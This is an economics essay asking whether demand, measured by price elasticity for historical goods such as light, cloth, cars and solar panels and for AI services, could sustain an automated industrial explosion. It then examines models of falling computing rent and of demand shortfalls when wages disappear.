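Between 1800 and 1900, the price of light fell 32-fold and spending on it per person rose sevenfold. Between 1900 and 2000, the price fell another 100-fold, but people used only about 50 times as much light, so their spending on it halved even though their incomes rose fivefold. These figures cover fuel and electricity but not lamps, for which Fouquet and Pearson could not find enough prices.

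The estimated price elasticity of demand for light was about 1.2 until the 1840s, peaked at 1.7 in the 1860s, fell below one around 1900, and has been between 0.4 and 0.8 since the 1920s. The estimated response to income changed even more. A 10 per cent rise in income increased the use of light by over 30 per cent in the 1880s and 1890s, and by about 3 per cent in 2000.

The mid-nineteenth-century rise in the price elasticity of demand for lighting does not fit Bessen's simplest model, in which demand becomes less elastic as a good gets cheaper. Fouquet and Pearson suggest that a little light helps only slightly in the dark, while enough of it lets people work, study and meet friends in the evening. Demand surged when gas, and later kerosene, made that much light affordable, and growth slowed once lit evenings had become ordinary. So demand for a product can become more responsive to price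 cuts for a time, which is encouraging for sellers of new products.

The estimates are less precise than they look. Each year's figure averages many overlapping fifty-year periods, and Fouquet and Pearson excluded some income elasticities from around 1850 to 1870 because they were large and negative. They accept that their results may be artefacts of the method. Tsao and Waide, who used much of the same data, concluded that both elasticities are close to one at all times, but the historical growth in light use counts against this. Light use per person grew about 220-fold in the nineteenth century and about 50-fold in the twentieth. If both elasticities had been one, it would have grown less than 60-fold in the nineteenth century and about 500-fold in the twentieth.

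A good whose price falls toward zero almost disappears from economic statistics. In an interview with Epoch AI, the economist Luis Garicano imagines a sector whose products become free. Consumers gain enormously, but the sector's contribution to GDP falls to zero. British lighting came close to this outcome. In *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, Harford (2025) discusses an essay by Garicano and makes the same point about farming, where another doubling of productivity would barely show up in GDP.

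The price of light fell 100-fold over the twentieth century. If an automated sector's output doubled every year, its prices would fall that much in ten years if demand had an elasticity of 1.5, and in four years if the elasticity were 0.6, which is closer to what Fouquet and Pearson found for lighting in that century.

### Cloth, steel and cars

The three American industries Bessen studied each grew rapidly after an invention cut costs. The power loom reached American cotton mills in 1814, the Bessemer steelmaking process followed in 1856, and Henry Ford introduced his assembly line for cars in 1913. In cotton textiles, output per hour of work rose nearly 30-fold during the nineteenth century while consumption of cotton cloth rose 100-fold, so mills hired more people even though each yard needed far less labour. By the end of the twentieth century, however, lower prices barely increased cloth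 sales.

| Product | Elasticity at the start | Elasticity at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars and trucks | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

On these figures, a 10 per cent price cut would have doubled the number of vehicles sold in 1910. In 2007, halving prices would have increased the number sold by only 11 per cent and reduced carmakers' revenue by 45 per cent.

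Bessen built his model to explain jobs, but it also tracks revenue. He assumes that competition pushes the price of cloth down to the cost of the labour in it. An industry's revenue then equals its wage bill, so the number of workers measures revenue in units of the going wage. American mills making cotton and synthetic cloth had about 350,000 production workers in 1950 and 120,000 in 1995. Bessen's model predicts 134,000 for 1995 from productivity and demand alone. If the model is right, the value of American cloth sales fell by about two-thirds relative to wages over those 45 years, mostly because mills became more productive and customers already had enough cloth.

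The data are counts of yards, tons and vehicles, unadjusted for quality, so a 2007 saloon and a Model T each count as one car. Carmakers protected their revenue by selling better cars, which these counts miss. The figure of 0.15 therefore shows that Americans wanted few additional vehicles, but it doesn't measure their demand for better ones.

In the model, demand also depends on a product's price relative to wages. For most of this history, cloth was getting cheaper while its buyers were getting richer, and both encouraged sales. Under the model, if automation reduced wages as fast as prices, people would buy no more cloth than before.

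### Ten times today's output

Binder argues that demand for physical goods would take time to satisfy because most people do not live like Americans, who may already have all the cloth they want. He estimates that raising everyone in the world to the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. He gives no breakdown, but the figure is plausible because output worldwide averages a little over $13,000 per person, and ten times that would be more than $130,000.

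A tenfold increase in output, which is a little over three doublings, would take almost 80 years at today's growth of roughly 3 per cent a year. If output doubled every year, it would take three years and four months.

Consumption would take longer than total output to grow tenfold, because people would not receive all of the extra output. In Binder's example of an economy that reinvests half of what it makes, output doubles every 20 months. People now consume about four-fifths of output but would consume only half in that economy, so output would have to rise 16-fold for consumption to rise tenfold. That takes four doublings, or six years and eight months. The slow start that Binder models would lengthen this. Binder writes that everyone could live like a wealthy American within about a decade of full automation.

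On Binder's figures, unmet needs could absorb rapid growth for roughly ten years, which is a good reason to doubt that demand would run out after one or two doublings. The figures do not show that growth could continue at that pace for several decades, and Binder does not claim that they do. He expects new technology to have transformed production long before demand runs short.

The estimate could easily be too low, because when goods become cheap, people find uses for them that nobody would have thought to list as needs. Someone in 1800 estimating how much light the population would use if everyone lived like the rich would have counted the candles in a country house. Light use per person has since risen nearly 12,000-fold.

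The British used 50 times more light in 2000 than in 1900, but spent about half as much per person on it. Manufacturing output could likewise grow tenfold and be extremely useful to people, yet bring its makers less income than they have now. The problem is worse if most of the goods go to the households that lack them, because those households have the least to spend. A family living on $3,000 a year would welcome a refrigerator, a motorbike and a concrete floor, but could pay very little for them.

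Part of a wealthy American's living standard comes from things factories cannot make, such as a house near the centre of San Francisco. When refrigerators cost almost nothing, people may spend what they save on land and other people's time, as Baumol's cost disease predicts.

### Whether new products renew demand

Even people who have enough of everything now on sale may want something new. Binder mentions custom-built mansions and round-the-clock personal care, which ordinary people could afford if production were cheap. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) gives the example of a pizzeria that gets more efficient as it grows. Eventually its customers tire of pizza and switch to hamburgers, whose production has its own room to improve. Manufacturing followed a similar course, with employment in the American car industry peaking almost a century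 after employment in textiles.

Demand for a new product is most elastic early on, when it has few buyers and a high price, so cutting the price raises revenue. A sector that kept launching products and earned most of each product's revenue in its early years might never have to rely on markets as saturated as the one for cloth.

Bessen finds that consumption in individual industries took off after inventions such as the power loom, rather than when other markets had filled up. This fits poorly with the theory that people work down a list of wants, buying the next item when they have enough of the last. If he is right, the robot-manufacturing sector would need a steady supply of inventions. AI might provide them, since automated research could design and test products much faster than people can. But the Foundation for American Innovation points out that ideas for making better pizza do not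 necessarily help with hamburgers, so progress might have to begin again with each product.

People also need time to discover what they want. A household has to hear about a new device, decide whether it is worth the trouble and find room for it, and both the number of households and their free time are limited. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that the comedian Jay Leno, who owns far more cars than he can drive, doesn't really consume most of them and that they are closer to savings. Additional output can avoid the limit on people's time if it goes into things that take none of the owner's time, such as better insulation, flood defences or medical research. Consumers have also been adopting new technology faster than they used to, and nobody knows how much faster they could adopt it.

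New products are a convincing reason to expect demand to keep growing over a lifetime, but a much weaker reason to expect it to keep doubling every year in an industrial explosion once basic needs are met. When output doubles in a year, the increase is as large as everything the economy made the year before. If people already had enough of existing goods, they would have to buy that amount of new ones within twelve months, and twice that amount in the next twelve. By comparison, the Bessemer process came 42 years after the power loom, and the assembly line came 57 years after that.

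### Solar panels

Solar panels are useful almost everywhere, and the world is short of clean electricity, so they might seem the last product to run out of buyers. Yet by the end of 2024 the world's factories could make more than 1,000 gigawatts of panels a year, while customers had installed only about 600 gigawatts that year. Figures from China's solar industry association show what this did to the largest exporter's income:

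| Year | Panels exported from China | Value of all Chinese solar exports |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 154 GW | $51 billion |
| 2023 | 212 GW | $48 billion |
| 2024 | 239 GW | $32 billion |

Over two years, the quantity of solar panels exported rose by 55 per cent, while the total value of solar exports fell by 37 per cent. If panels accounted for all of that value, the price elasticity of demand would be about a half. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because the total also includes wafers and cells, whose export volumes were growing too. This elasticity is a poor guide to the long run, since companies were selling at a loss to keep their factories open.

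Even if the recovery of early 2026 lasted all year, China's solar exports would be worth only about $38 billion, a quarter less than in 2022. Six of the largest Chinese solar manufacturers, including LONGi and Trina, lost a combined $5 billion or so in 2024 and at least as much in 2025. An automated sector with the same finances would have had to buy more inputs from outside as its income shrank.

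Solar manufacturers built more capacity than they could sell even though few people have all the cheap electricity they could use, so this was different from the satiation seen with cloth. A panel is useless until someone has found a site, obtained a permit, mounted it and connected it to a grid that can take the power. The panel is often only a small part of the total cost, so halving its price makes the finished system only slightly cheaper. Humanoid makers have also built more capacity than they can sell, but because their robots cannot yet do enough. An automated sector that also installed panels and built power lines could remove part of the solar bottleneck, though it would still need land and permission from people outside it.

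### How trading partners have received China's exports

China's exports are the largest current test of how much additional manufacturing the rest of the world will take from one place. They grew by 5.5 per cent in 2025 to about $3.8 trillion, and the country's trade surplus reached a record of almost $1.2 trillion, according to Chinese customs. The total hides large changes in where the goods went:

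| Destination | Change in the value of China's exports, 2025 |
|---|---|
| United States | −20% |
| European Union | +8% |
| South-East Asia | +13% |
| Africa | +26% |

American tariffs explain most of the fall in Chinese sales to the United States. The United States raised its new tariffs on Chinese goods to 145 per cent in April 2025, cut them to 30 per cent in May and lowered them by another ten percentage points in November. Chinese exporters more than made up for the lost sales by selling more to other countries, so the world as a whole absorbed the extra goods and spent more on Chinese exports in total.

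Other governments have put up barriers to Chinese goods. The European Union has charged extra duties of up to 35.3 per cent on Chinese electric cars since October 2024, on top of its usual 10 per cent. In January 2026 Mexico introduced tariffs of up to 50 per cent on many goods from China and other countries with which it has no trade agreement. That month Canada instead agreed to admit up to 49,000 Chinese electric cars a year at a tariff of 6.1 per cent, having previously charged an extra 100 per cent.

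Import barriers are evidence that customers want the goods, since a government has no need to tax imports that nobody would buy. Governments use them to protect domestic manufacturers and their workers, and would have a much stronger reason to do so against a sector that could undercut every factory in the world. A tariff can also cut the sector's revenue even if people want its goods as much as before. If a buyer will pay $20,000 for a car and the tariff is 100 per cent, the maker receives $10,000. Chinese companies could send goods to Africa and South-East Asia instead when America became harder to enter, but that works only while other large markets stay open.

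### A tenfold rise over four years or over forty

Manufacturing output would have to grow by about 6 per cent a year to rise tenfold in forty years, and by 78 per cent a year to do so in four.

The slower pace has precedents. Between 1850 and 1900, total light use in Britain grew about 30-fold, which is equivalent to a tenfold rise every 34 years, and spending on light rose as well. At today's prices, 6 per cent growth would add about $1 trillion to world manufacturing in the first year, while 78 per cent would add more than $12 trillion. The increase in China's exports that accompanied so many new tariffs in 2025 was about $0.2 trillion. (Exports and value added are different measures, so this is only a rough comparison of scale.)

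The time the automated sector takes to expand also affects its finances, because buyers' incomes grow in the meantime. The table assumes that incomes outside the sector rise by 2 per cent a year and that demand from these buyers rises in proportion. It also assumes that the sector starts with just enough revenue to pay for its bought-in inputs and always sells the same fraction of its output. It uses elasticities of 1.2, as for British lighting before 1850, and 0.6, as for British lighting in 2000.

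| Time for output to rise tenfold | Elasticity | Revenue compared with the start | Yearly cut needed in bought-in inputs per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 1.2 | 1.6 times | 37% |
| 40 years | 1.2 | 2.8 times | 3% |
| 4 years | 0.6 | A quarter | 60% |
| 40 years | 0.6 | Four-fifths | 6% |

Over forty years, even inelastic demand leaves the sector with most of its original revenue, and it can balance its budget by cutting its inputs more slowly than the most successful industries have. With an elasticity of 1.2, it must cut them by 3 per cent a year, only slightly faster than American private business as a whole has saved labour since 1950. Over four years, the record of past industries gives no reason to think the sector could cut its inputs fast enough. It would need AI to replace its outside suppliers at an unprecedented speed, or customers whose incomes were growing much faster than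 2 per cent a year.

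## Demand for AI services

Making a car or robot for sale takes steel and machine time that the automated sector could have used to grow, whereas an AI service, such as drafting a contract or fixing a program, takes some electricity and a little time on a server that the sector keeps. Binder's $425,000 server, which replaces more than a hundred workers, pays for itself in about a week. If competition cut the price of that work to a hundredth of what people charge, the server would still earn about $220,000 a year and pay for itself in about two years, leaving out electricity.

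AI services are also easy to deliver, because customers need an internet connection rather than the site, permit and installer that a solar panel requires. About three-quarters of US wages, around $8 trillion a year, go to people in non-physical jobs, such as accountants, programmers, nurses and teachers. They earn roughly $80,000 on average, compared with $50,000 in physical jobs. AI can do only part of this work at present, but companies already pay for AI services on a large scale, which they do not yet do for humanoid robots.

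### Prices and revenue

In *The plunging price of thought*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. He tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five standard tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75 per cent on a PhD-level science exam for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

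*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of the report (Roodman and Bye, 2026), finds that prices fall 7- to 10-fold a year for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. The decline is fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, at 75-fold a year, and slows to about fivefold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates ranging from about threefold to a thousandfold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance.

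One reader of the summary objected that a test score is not a finished piece of work. A company also pays for failed attempts, checking and the person who signs off the result, and these costs probably fall much more slowly than the price of AI services. Like the cost of installing a robot, they limit how much price cuts raise demand.

Revenue has grown quickly despite falling prices. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to a securities filing. OpenAI's was reportedly $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier. (The two totals are not strictly comparable, because Anthropic counts sales through cloud companies in full and OpenAI does not.) But growth slowed in the second half of the year. Anthropic's revenue rose 47 per cent from the second quarter to the third, after rising 144 per cent the quarter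 before. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November and had hardly changed in two months, though OpenAI says it is growing rapidly.

An elasticity calculated from these trends reflects more than how customers respond to a price cut. If prices fell 13-fold while Anthropic's revenue rose 12-fold, the company must have sold about 158 times as much AI work, which would imply an elasticity of 2.0. The same calculation for OpenAI gives 1.4. But Anthropic may have won customers from rivals, and both companies sold models in 2026 that could do things no model could do at any price in 2025. Millions of people also started using AI for the first time.

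Customers did not necessarily pay 13 times less, either. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of matching GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of 2023, fell about a thousandfold in two years. Yet the average price developers paid stayed fairly stable during 2025, at about $1 per million input tokens and $2 to $4 per million output tokens. (A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.) Many customers moved to better models as old ones got cheaper.

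### How usage responds to price

Demirer and colleagues also estimated the elasticity directly, with data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can buy access to hundreds of models. Several companies often host the same open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) at different prices. The researchers compared daily prices and usage across these hosts, using about 32,500 observations from 2025.

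| What the comparison holds constant | Elasticity |
|---|---|
| The date | 0.55 |
| The date and the model | 1.08 |
| The model on that date, and the host's usual popularity with that model's users | 1.11 |

The first figure is too low because better models cost more and attract more users. The last is the most credible, although its margin of error runs from about 0.7 to 1.5. It mostly measures how readily customers switch between hosts, which adds nothing to total demand. Demirer and colleagues therefore conclude that the elasticity for the whole market is below one in the short run, but could be higher over several years because firms take time to decide what to use AI for.

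*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026) groups models by company and by tier, such as flagship or budget, and follows them from August 2025 to February 2026. It estimates an average elasticity of 0.78, which rises to 1.10 if OpenRouter is assumed to have a larger market share. Like the earlier estimate, these figures include switching between products.

OpenAI's price cuts in summer 2026 were closer to an experiment. The company cut the prices of two new models, Terra and Luna, but kept its flagship, Sol, at full price for the first three weeks. The first two rows of the table come from OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, and the third from OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026). For the last row, EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) gives the changes in tokens and spending, which imply the change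 in price. The final column is the constant elasticity that would link the changes in price and tokens.

| OpenRouter in 2026 | Price | Tokens used | Spending | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terra discount, July–August | −60% | 5.6 times | 2.2 times | 1.9 |
| Luna discount, July–August | −90% | 13.8 times | 1.4 times | 1.1 |
| All paid use, early January to late November | −84% | 52 times | 8.4 times | 2.2 |
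| All paid use, four weeks to mid-November | −28% | 1.4 times | No change | 1.0 |

Use of Sol rose only 11 per cent during the discounts, so a general surge in demand does not explain the jump in use of Terra and Luna. But all three models were less than three weeks old when the discounts began, and some customers would have started using the two cheaper ones anyway. Many probably also switched from other models, since Terra and Luna's share of all tokens rose from 0.7 to 7.8 per cent. The elasticity of demand for AI as a whole is therefore probably lower than these two figures.

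The figure of 2.2 for the whole year has a different flaw, which is that the average price per token fell partly because customers were buying a different product. Early in the year most tokens went to people typing questions. By November 79 per cent went to agents, programs that carry out long tasks in many steps and reread their instructions and earlier work at each one. Providers charge much less for text a model has recently processed, so agents use enormous numbers of very cheap tokens.

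Spending stopped rising in the autumn even though prices were still falling, which means an elasticity of about one. EconoTimes reports that OpenRouter's measure of elasticity dropped from 5.5 in the second quarter to 1.2 in the fourth. Kedrosky (2026), in *Chart of the Day*, interprets the data as showing an elasticity approaching zero, but at zero, spending would have fallen by the same percentage as prices.

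OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers, but ordinary American businesses show a similar slowdown. Fortune (2026) reported in September that the price they paid per million tokens had fallen from $1.15 in March to 68 cents, according to the payments company Ramp. The top 1 per cent of spenders, who provide about 80 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's business revenue, cut spending per employee by nearly 10 per cent in August. One month does not establish a trend, and companies may simply have stopped wasting tokens.

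Whether the elasticity is slightly above or below one matters far more for AI than for cloth or cars, because the quantity of AI work can grow so quickly. If better software lets each computer do ten times as much work every year, and the sector also doubles its number of computers, it has 20 times as much AI work to sell.

| Elasticity | Revenue after one year | Revenue after three years |
|---|---|---|
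| 0.8 | 0.5 times | 0.1 times |
| 1.0 | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| 1.1 | 1.3 times | 2.3 times |
| 1.3 | 2 times | 8 times |
| 2.0 | 4.5 times | 89 times |

At an elasticity of 1.3, AI revenue would double every year and could keep up with input costs that also doubled. The same elasticity would be far too low for manufactured goods, because the sector would need materials for each extra unit. The available estimates range from just under one to about two, so they don't establish whether AI revenue would rise sharply or fall.

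### When computing outruns the problems

*The Economics of Superabundant AI* (Garicano 2025) describes one way revenue from AI could collapse. It builds on a model by Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs in which the economy has a limited number of problems worth solving, and each unit of computing can attempt one problem at a time. The price of computing depends on whether computing or problems run out first.

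Suppose there are 1,000 problems, each worth $100 to solve, and AI can solve 80 per cent of them without help. Each attempt uses one unit of computing and is worth $80 on average. With only 900 units, customers compete for computing, so each unit rents for the full $80. With 1,100 units, 100 stand idle. Their owners would rather accept $70 than nothing, other owners have to match them, and the undercutting continues until the rent reaches zero. The $80 then goes to whoever controls the problems, such as a hospital with patients to diagnose.

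Garicano then lets entrepreneurs create new problems at a fixed cost per problem. This cost covers turning a messy need into a task that AI can attempt, which includes specifying the job, supplying the data and checking the result. If it is $30, entrepreneurs keep creating problems until they have used up the spare computing, and each unit of computing earns the remaining $50.

| Units of computing | Total rent if the 1,000 problems are all there are | Total rent if new problems cost $30 each |
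|---|---|---|
| 500 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| 900 | $72,000 | $72,000 |
| 1,100 | 0 | $55,000 |
| 2,000 | 0 | $100,000 |

The table leaves out people who also solve problems, though Garicano's model includes them. If setting up a new problem cost $80 or more, nobody would create any, and computing would again earn nothing once it exceeded the original 1,000.

The sudden drop to zero comes from assuming that all problems are equally valuable. Some are worth thousands of dollars and others a few cents, so a growing supply of computing would lower the price gradually, as with the town's uses for cloth. Owners would switch their computers off before the rent fell below the cost of electricity, but they could still lose most of what they had paid for the hardware. The opposite assumption, that new problems always cost the same and are worth as much as the old ones, is just as strong because it rules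 out satiation.

In Garicano's model, when computing is plentiful, AI companies are worse off if their systems still need supervision. If every task needs a person to take responsibility for it, people become the scarce input and receive all the income. Garicano gives the example of radiology. By 2017 AI could beat radiologists on some tests, yet demand for radiologists and their pay have since reached record highs, partly because of legal liability. If a doctor had to sign each diagnosis, an automated sector that sold diagnoses might have to leave most of the fee to the doctor.

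Computing was still scarce in 2026. The investor Tunguz quotes the heads of Alphabet and Amazon saying they cannot meet demand, and notes that Anthropic launched Fable 5 in July at $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of Opus 5. Customers evidently had valuable problems that cheaper models could not solve. But a shortage today is weak evidence that computing would stay scarce if the robot-manufacturing sector built its own data centres. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. The number of valuable problems would have to grow as fast to keep the price up.

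### New uses and AI customers

The usual reply is that cheaper AI creates new uses. Economists call the strongest form of this effect the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who noticed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal. Torsten Slok, the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, sees the same effect in AI, arguing that companies respond to cheaper tokens by running more agents and automating more of their work. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the price of a token had fallen by more than 90 per cent since 2023, while an index of spending on language models had doubled since late 2025.

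Demirer and colleagues found some support for this in usage data from the weeks around new model releases. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of the previous version fell almost as much as use of the new one rose. But when Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was fast and cheap but not especially capable, total usage grew and no other popular model lost much. Something else might have increased usage in the same weeks, but the contrast suggests that a low price can lead people to use AI for work that nobody was giving it before.

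Some uses of AI already seem close to the point where a more capable model would add little. In late 2025, developers paid an average of 17 cents per million input tokens for translation and $1.40 for improving web pages' rankings in search engines. Translators of routine text had little reason to buy a better model, and even a free one would not give them more documents to translate. For programming, however, people chose some of the most capable models.

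AI systems also use AI services, and their demand might have no natural limit. In October 2026 the average request from an agent on OpenRouter contained 86,200 tokens, about 24 times as many as the average request from a person. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper estimate that nearly 2 billion agents could soon exist if they ran on cheap models.

An agent has no income. If a law firm's agent uses ten other models to check a contract, the firm pays, and it will not pay more than the contract is worth to it. Agents accounted for 79 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens in November but only 54 per cent of spending on the platform. An agent that works for one of the sector's own factories brings the sector no outside money.

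The sector can also save money by replacing outside suppliers, such as engineering firms, with AI. These savings do not depend on what customers will pay for AI, so they would remain even if a glut pushed the price of AI services close to zero.

### Competition from open-weight models

Open-weight models are a serious threat to the prices AI companies charge. Their share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 31 per cent in the first week of December 2025 to 78 per cent in the week of 23 November 2026. Only a closed model's maker and licensed partners can offer it, and Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models were roughly 90 per cent cheaper at equal test scores. Ramp's data show that the most advanced models' share of usage by American firms also fell, from about 53 per cent in early August to 45 per cent by September.

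Closed models still account for nearly three-quarters of spending on OpenRouter because they charge, on average, at least seven times as much per token as open-weight models. If they had to match open-weight prices and usage stayed the same, total spending on the platform would fall by about two-thirds.

There are reasons to think this will not happen soon. Lisk found that when one closed model became more expensive, customers moved mainly to other closed models and hardly at all to open-weight ones, but his data end in February 2026, before most of the open-weight surge. Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that open-weight models threaten the leading companies less than it appears, because those companies are also quickly making each level of performance cheaper. That would help them keep their customers, but not necessarily their revenue. After OpenAI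 cut Luna's list price by 80 per cent in July, it had to sell five times as much to earn the same amount.

A price cut reduces profits less if costs fall too. OpenAI reports that one set of software improvements reduced the cost of running its model by 20 per cent. Competition would probably push prices down towards the cost of running the models in any case. In his interview with Epoch AI, Garicano observes that users switch whenever a rival releases a slightly better model, and that a company might keep them only if its system stored so much about them that leaving became inconvenient.

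Which models win matters less to the automated sector as a whole than who runs them. If the sector owns the data centres, it can still earn outside money by renting out computing for open-weight models. But it would lose the premium that closed models now earn, and its income would depend on the rent for computing, which collapses in Garicano's model when there is more computing capacity than there are problems to use it on.

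### What the revenue could buy

At their latest rates, Anthropic and OpenAI together have revenue of almost $120 billion a year, about 8 per cent of what American businesses spend on equipment. But Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, out of revenue of $17 billion. If OpenAI spent the same fraction of its revenue, the two would have about $50 billion a year left to cover staff and all other costs.

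With $50 billion, an automated sector could buy more than 1.6 million robots at $30,000 each, over twice the number of industrial robots that the world's factories installed in 2025. It could grow much more by buying only what it could not make. If its inputs initially cost $10 billion, the sector could double in size twice before they cost more than $50 billion. If it also made its own chips and power equipment, more of the $120 billion would be available, enough for three doublings.

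After that, AI revenue would have to grow as fast as the sector. A bill that doubles every year rises by 19 per cent a quarter. Anthropic's revenue grew at more than twice that rate even in its slower third quarter, while OpenAI's sales grew more slowly than the required rate in the autumn.

Replacing existing office work would not sustain such growth for long. If AI did half of all non-physical work in the United States for a tenth of what people now earn for it, the sector would receive about $400 billion a year, a little over three times what Anthropic and OpenAI earn now. Sales in other countries would add to this, but two or three more doublings of the input bill could use up that extra money too. AI services could therefore pay for the first few years of an industrial explosion, when the sector would still depend most on outside suppliers. They could pay for many more years only if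 AI did a great deal of work that nobody pays for today.

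## Where buyers' income comes from when machines do the work

If the automated sector earned $400 billion a year by taking over half of America's non-physical work, workers would lose about $4 trillion in wages. Employers would keep the other $3.6 trillion as profit or pass it on to their customers through lower prices. Whether anyone could afford the sector's output would then depend on what employers and customers did with that money.

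### Ford's argument

Martin Ford, who published his first book on automation in 2009, thinks they would spend far too little of it. In *Why the Robot Revolution May Turn Out Worse than you Think*, he argues that every product must eventually reach a person or a government that wants it for its own sake. Businesses also buy things, but only to make something else, so their purchases depend on these final buyers. Most consumers get their money from jobs. A robot that takes over a job uses electricity and spare parts, but "that machine does not go out and consume". If nobody could afford cars, a carmaker would switch its robots off. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of US GDP, so Ford expects a mass-market economy to struggle as wages disappear. Investors would also stop backing new products that few people could buy.

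One of Ford's readers replied that England had a booming market in consumer goods in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, when most people were too poor to buy them. Production can shift towards richer customers. Firms can also buy machines from one another for years before anyone consumes what the machines make. But neither possibility accounts for where the automated sector's outside customers would get their money, which the sector needs for as long as it has suppliers to pay.

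Ford's argument is weakest when the sector replaces its own suppliers. Suppose it stops paying an outside mechanic $60,000 a year because a robot can now do the repairs. The mechanic may stop buying the sector's goods, but he cannot have been spending more than $60,000 of his wages on them, so the sector saves at least as much as it loses. The danger comes when other firms replace their workers. If a law firm uses the sector's AI to replace a paralegal, the sector may lose the paralegal as a customer, while most of the savings go to the firm's partners or clients.

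### Following the money

The money that the sector pays for inputs goes to landowners, mining companies, energy firms and the workers it still needs. These people also buy from one another. A miner pays a barber, who pays a landlord, but this only moves the money around within the outside economy. It returns to the sector when someone buys the sector's goods, lends it money or buys its shares. For all outsiders together,

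income from the sector = purchases from the sector + money put into the sector + money held back

Money in a bank account counts as held back only if nobody borrows it and spends it.

Suppose a sector pays its suppliers $10 billion a year, and outsiders spend 20 cents of every dollar they receive on the sector's goods and 80 cents on one another's. The sector gets back $2 billion when the suppliers spend their income, $1.6 billion when the people they bought from do the same, and eventually the whole $10 billion. If outsiders instead hold back 10 cents and spend only 70 cents on one another's goods, the sector gets back $6.7 billion and the other $3.3 billion goes unspent. Outsiders always have enough income to cover what the sector pays its suppliers, because their income comes from those payments.

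How much the sector sells still depends on who receives the money. Suppose half of the $10 billion goes to 50,000 workers, who earn $100,000 each and spend it all on machine-made goods. The other half goes to ten mine owners, who receive $500 million each but want only $10 million worth of these goods each. The sector sells $5.1 billion worth of goods, and the mine owners have $4.9 billion left.

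| What the mine owners do with the $4.9 billion | Sector's outside sales | Outside finance | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it in cash | $5.1 billion | None | $4.9 billion |
| Buy shares in the sector | $5.1 billion | $4.9 billion | None |
| Hire people who buy machine-made goods | $10 billion | None | None |
| Buy land from one another | $5.1 billion | None | $4.9 billion, until a seller spends the money |

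The optimistic answer is that people will still be paid to work. Albrecht argues in *You are not a horse* that when some things get cheap, people buy other things, and some of those take a lot of human work. Demand for labour would disappear only if human work disappeared from every stage of making everything people buy. This is a good reason to expect some wages to survive. But each mine owner would have to employ 49,000 people at $100,000 each to spend $4.9 billion on staff. If the same money were spread over a million households, each could spend its share by hiring just a piano teacher or a carer for a few hours a week.

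Even when all the money the sector pays outsiders comes back, the sector may have to sell more goods to earn it, because its prices fall once outsiders have most of what they want. That leaves less of its output for its own mines and factories.

### A model in which output shrinks

In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the economist Alex Imas works out when a lack of spending could shrink the whole economy. He begins with an island where 100 workers catch fish and pick coconuts with equipment owned by ten people. Each owner wants ten fish and ten coconuts a day. When machines take over fishing, the workers move to the coconut groves, fish get cheaper and output rises. When machines take over the groves too, the workers have no income. The machines could produce 10,000 fish and coconuts a day, but the owners want only 200.

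His model replaces the islanders' fixed appetites with a marginal propensity to consume, the fraction of an extra unit of income that a person spends on consumption. Workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners 20 cents. People also buy a certain amount whatever their income, which he calls baseline consumption. Because one person's spending is another's income, each purchase leads to further purchases, and the total comes to

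output = baseline consumption / (1 − average propensity to consume)

The average depends on the labour share. If workers receive 60 per cent of income, it is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. Imas then supposes that AI cuts the labour share to 5 per cent and lowers prices by 30 per cent. Baseline consumption rises only a little, because people already have most of what they want.

| | Before | After |
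|---|---|---|
| Labour share | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Average propensity to consume | 0.62 | 0.235 |
| Baseline consumption | 38 | 40 |
| Output | 38 / 0.38 = 100 | 40 / 0.765 = 52 |

Output falls by nearly half even though the economy could produce more than before.

The fall in output depends on what owners do with the money they don't spend on consumption. If output stayed at 100, people would consume 63.5 (the baseline of 40 plus 23.5 per cent of their income), leaving 36.5 unsold. Imas sets investment to zero in this version to isolate the effect of redistribution, so nobody buys the rest and firms cut production. If owners spent 36.5 on new machines, output would stay at 100. If they spent 60, it would rise to 131, provided factories could make that much.

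Imas therefore adds investment in a second version. When owners want to save more, interest rates normally fall until firms borrow the savings and invest them. But rates cannot fall far below zero, because savers can hold cash instead. If firms still want to borrow less than owners want to save, output falls until people's lower incomes reduce their saving to match. In Imas's example, investment starts at 15 per cent of output. After the labour share collapses, investment would have to exceed 50 per cent to keep output at 100, but output drops to about 37. His figures match a baseline consumption of 23 and investment that stays at 15 per cent of output, since 23 / (1 − 0.235 − 0.15) is about 37.

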